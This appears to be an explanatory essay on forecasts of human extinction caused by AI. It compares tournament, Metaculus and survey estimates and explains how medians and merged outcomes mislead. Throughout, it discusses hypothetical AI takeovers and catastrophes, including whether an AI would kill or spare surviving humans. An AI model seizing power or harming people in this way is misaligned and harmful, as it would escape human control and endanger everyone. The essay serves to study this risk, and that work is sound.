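Most forecasters have estimated the chance of extinction without first assuming a takeover. The largest organised attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions. They gave separate forecasts for catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and for extinction, which included any fall in the human population to below 5,000.

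| Median forecast for 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Second row divided by first | 25% | 18% |

The experts thought an AI catastrophe nearly six times as likely as the superforecasters did, but the ratios in the last row are much closer together, at about one in five for both groups. Each ratio divides a group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe. Those two medians can come from different people, so the ratio can't be read as the group's estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction.

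Suppose there were only three experts:

| Expert | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 3% | 75% |
| B | 12% | 0.6% | 5% |
| C | 40% | 36% | 90% |

The medians are again 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, with a ratio of 25%, although nobody in the group believes a figure close to 25%. Using averages would be better in one respect, because their ratio is what a single forecaster with the group's average beliefs would think. The average forecast is 18.7% for catastrophe and 13.2% for extinction, which gives a ratio of 71%. But that ratio depends mostly on expert C, who thinks catastrophe is likely. The best method would be to calculate each person's own ratio or ask them for the conditional probability directly.

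This problem is serious for the tournament because its participants disagreed widely. Even excluding those who answered zero, 5% of the forecasts for extinction from AI were below one in a million and 5% were above 37%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants had four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side's views changed materially.

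By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so more, which is a good reason to distrust their low figures for an AI catastrophe. It is less clear how this should affect the ratio, because a more capable AI could kill the survivors more easily but could also give up less by sparing them.

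### Metaculus

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question much closer to the conditional one, on whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, will reduce the human population by 95% or more. A catastrophe here means a fall in population of at least 10% within five years, and the remaining deaths can take up to 25 years. In mid-2026, the forecast from 329 people was 30%.

That forecast has fallen sharply. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series*, which includes the question, showed it at 68% in October 2024, with 226 forecasters. A later copy of the page, Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019), showed 45%, with only 15 more forecasters and the middle half of predictions between 13% and 86%. By August 2025 the forecast was 22%. No event in those ten months could have provided enough evidence about what an AI would do after a catastrophe to justify so large a change.

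Killing 95% of people would still leave 400 million. Metaculus' *Will extinction occur within 20 years of the human population falling below* (2021) covers the remaining step to extinction, for disasters of any cause. Its forecast, from just 44 people, was once 29% and later 22%. Multiplying 30% by 22% gives about a 7% chance that an AI catastrophe would end in extinction, well below the tournament's ratios.

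Other forecasts on the site imply a higher figure. In October 2025, a forecast shown beside jzima's question (2017) about human extinction put the chance of a population fall of at least 10% by 2100 at 33%. Users also gave a 27% chance that a global catastrophe, if one occurred, would be due to AI. Multiplying these implies about a 9% chance of an AI catastrophe. The forecast was 2% on lbiii's question (2024), *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*. Dividing 2% by 9% gives about 22%, roughly three times the result of the other calculation.

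The two results don't strictly contradict each other. A population of 4,999 is not extinct, and survivors of an AI catastrophe, unlike survivors of a pandemic, might face a continuing enemy. But some of the site's forecasts are hard to reconcile. Users gave a 1% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction within five years of the arrival of AGI (AI with broadly human-level abilities), although they expected AGI in the 2030s. Different people answered each question, and nobody can collect points for correctly predicting extinction, so forecasters have little reason to make their answers consistent.

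If there is an AI catastrophe this century, Metaculus users expect it around April 2036. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) puts the last person's death around February 2046. The first date covers every AI catastrophe and the second only those that end in extinction, which may tend to happen later, so the ten-year gap is not an estimate of how long killing the survivors would take.

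### Surveys that merge the outcomes

Surveys of AI researchers usually combine extinction with other disasters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Respondents who expected a permanent dictatorship could have given the same answer as those who expected everyone to die.

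In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25%. One added that the chance of extinction alone was below 10%, but that the chance of disempowerment was significant. Another thought extinction was quite likely if people lost power. These two disagree about how likely disempowerment is to lead to extinction, but because the question combined both outcomes, we can't tell how many respondents agree with each of them.

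The Forecasting Research Institute also used a combined outcome when it brought together people worried about AI and people who were sceptical. One of the researchers, posting online as Jhrosenberg, explained that "existential catastrophe" in that study meant either extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, defined partly as a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. The two groups' forecasts were about 20 percentage points apart, and neither moved much towards the other.

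Writers sometimes cite estimates that combine extinction with other outcomes as if they covered extinction alone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports Ord's estimate of one in six as the probability of human extinction by 2100. In *The Precipice*, Ord gives it as the risk over the next century of existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent collapse that leaves survivors. *The Economics of p(doom)* also gives a Metaculus average, as of March 2026, of 5% for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 of those percentage points. That average does not show whether the last survivors of a near-extinction would also die.

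Public estimates from 2026 are often no easier to use. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September 2026. His estimate is specifically about extinction, but it isn't conditional on a takeover. If all of that risk comes from AI takeovers, it implies only that he thinks a takeover within the decade would have at least a 10% chance of killing everyone. Axios reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, recently put his p(doom) at 10–20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

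### What lies behind the disagreement

Some of the variation may reflect how much people have studied the subject. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to learn them.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. For example, LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is very low, disagrees with Yampolskiy, who thinks disaster is almost certain, about how fast AI will improve and whether people could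 recover from its failures. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what current AI can do.

Estimates of what follows a takeover fit the same pattern. Greenblatt's most sceptical commenter shared many of his intuitions and agreed that an AI might spare people if it cared about them even slightly, but came to "very different probabilities" because the commenter thought an AI was very unlikely to care even that much. Whether someone puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 25% or 90% mostly depends on how likely they think that slight care is. Averaging the two figures wouldn't reveal how often takeovers end in extinction, because none has happened. Christiano advises readers to treat his own percentages as having half a significant figure.
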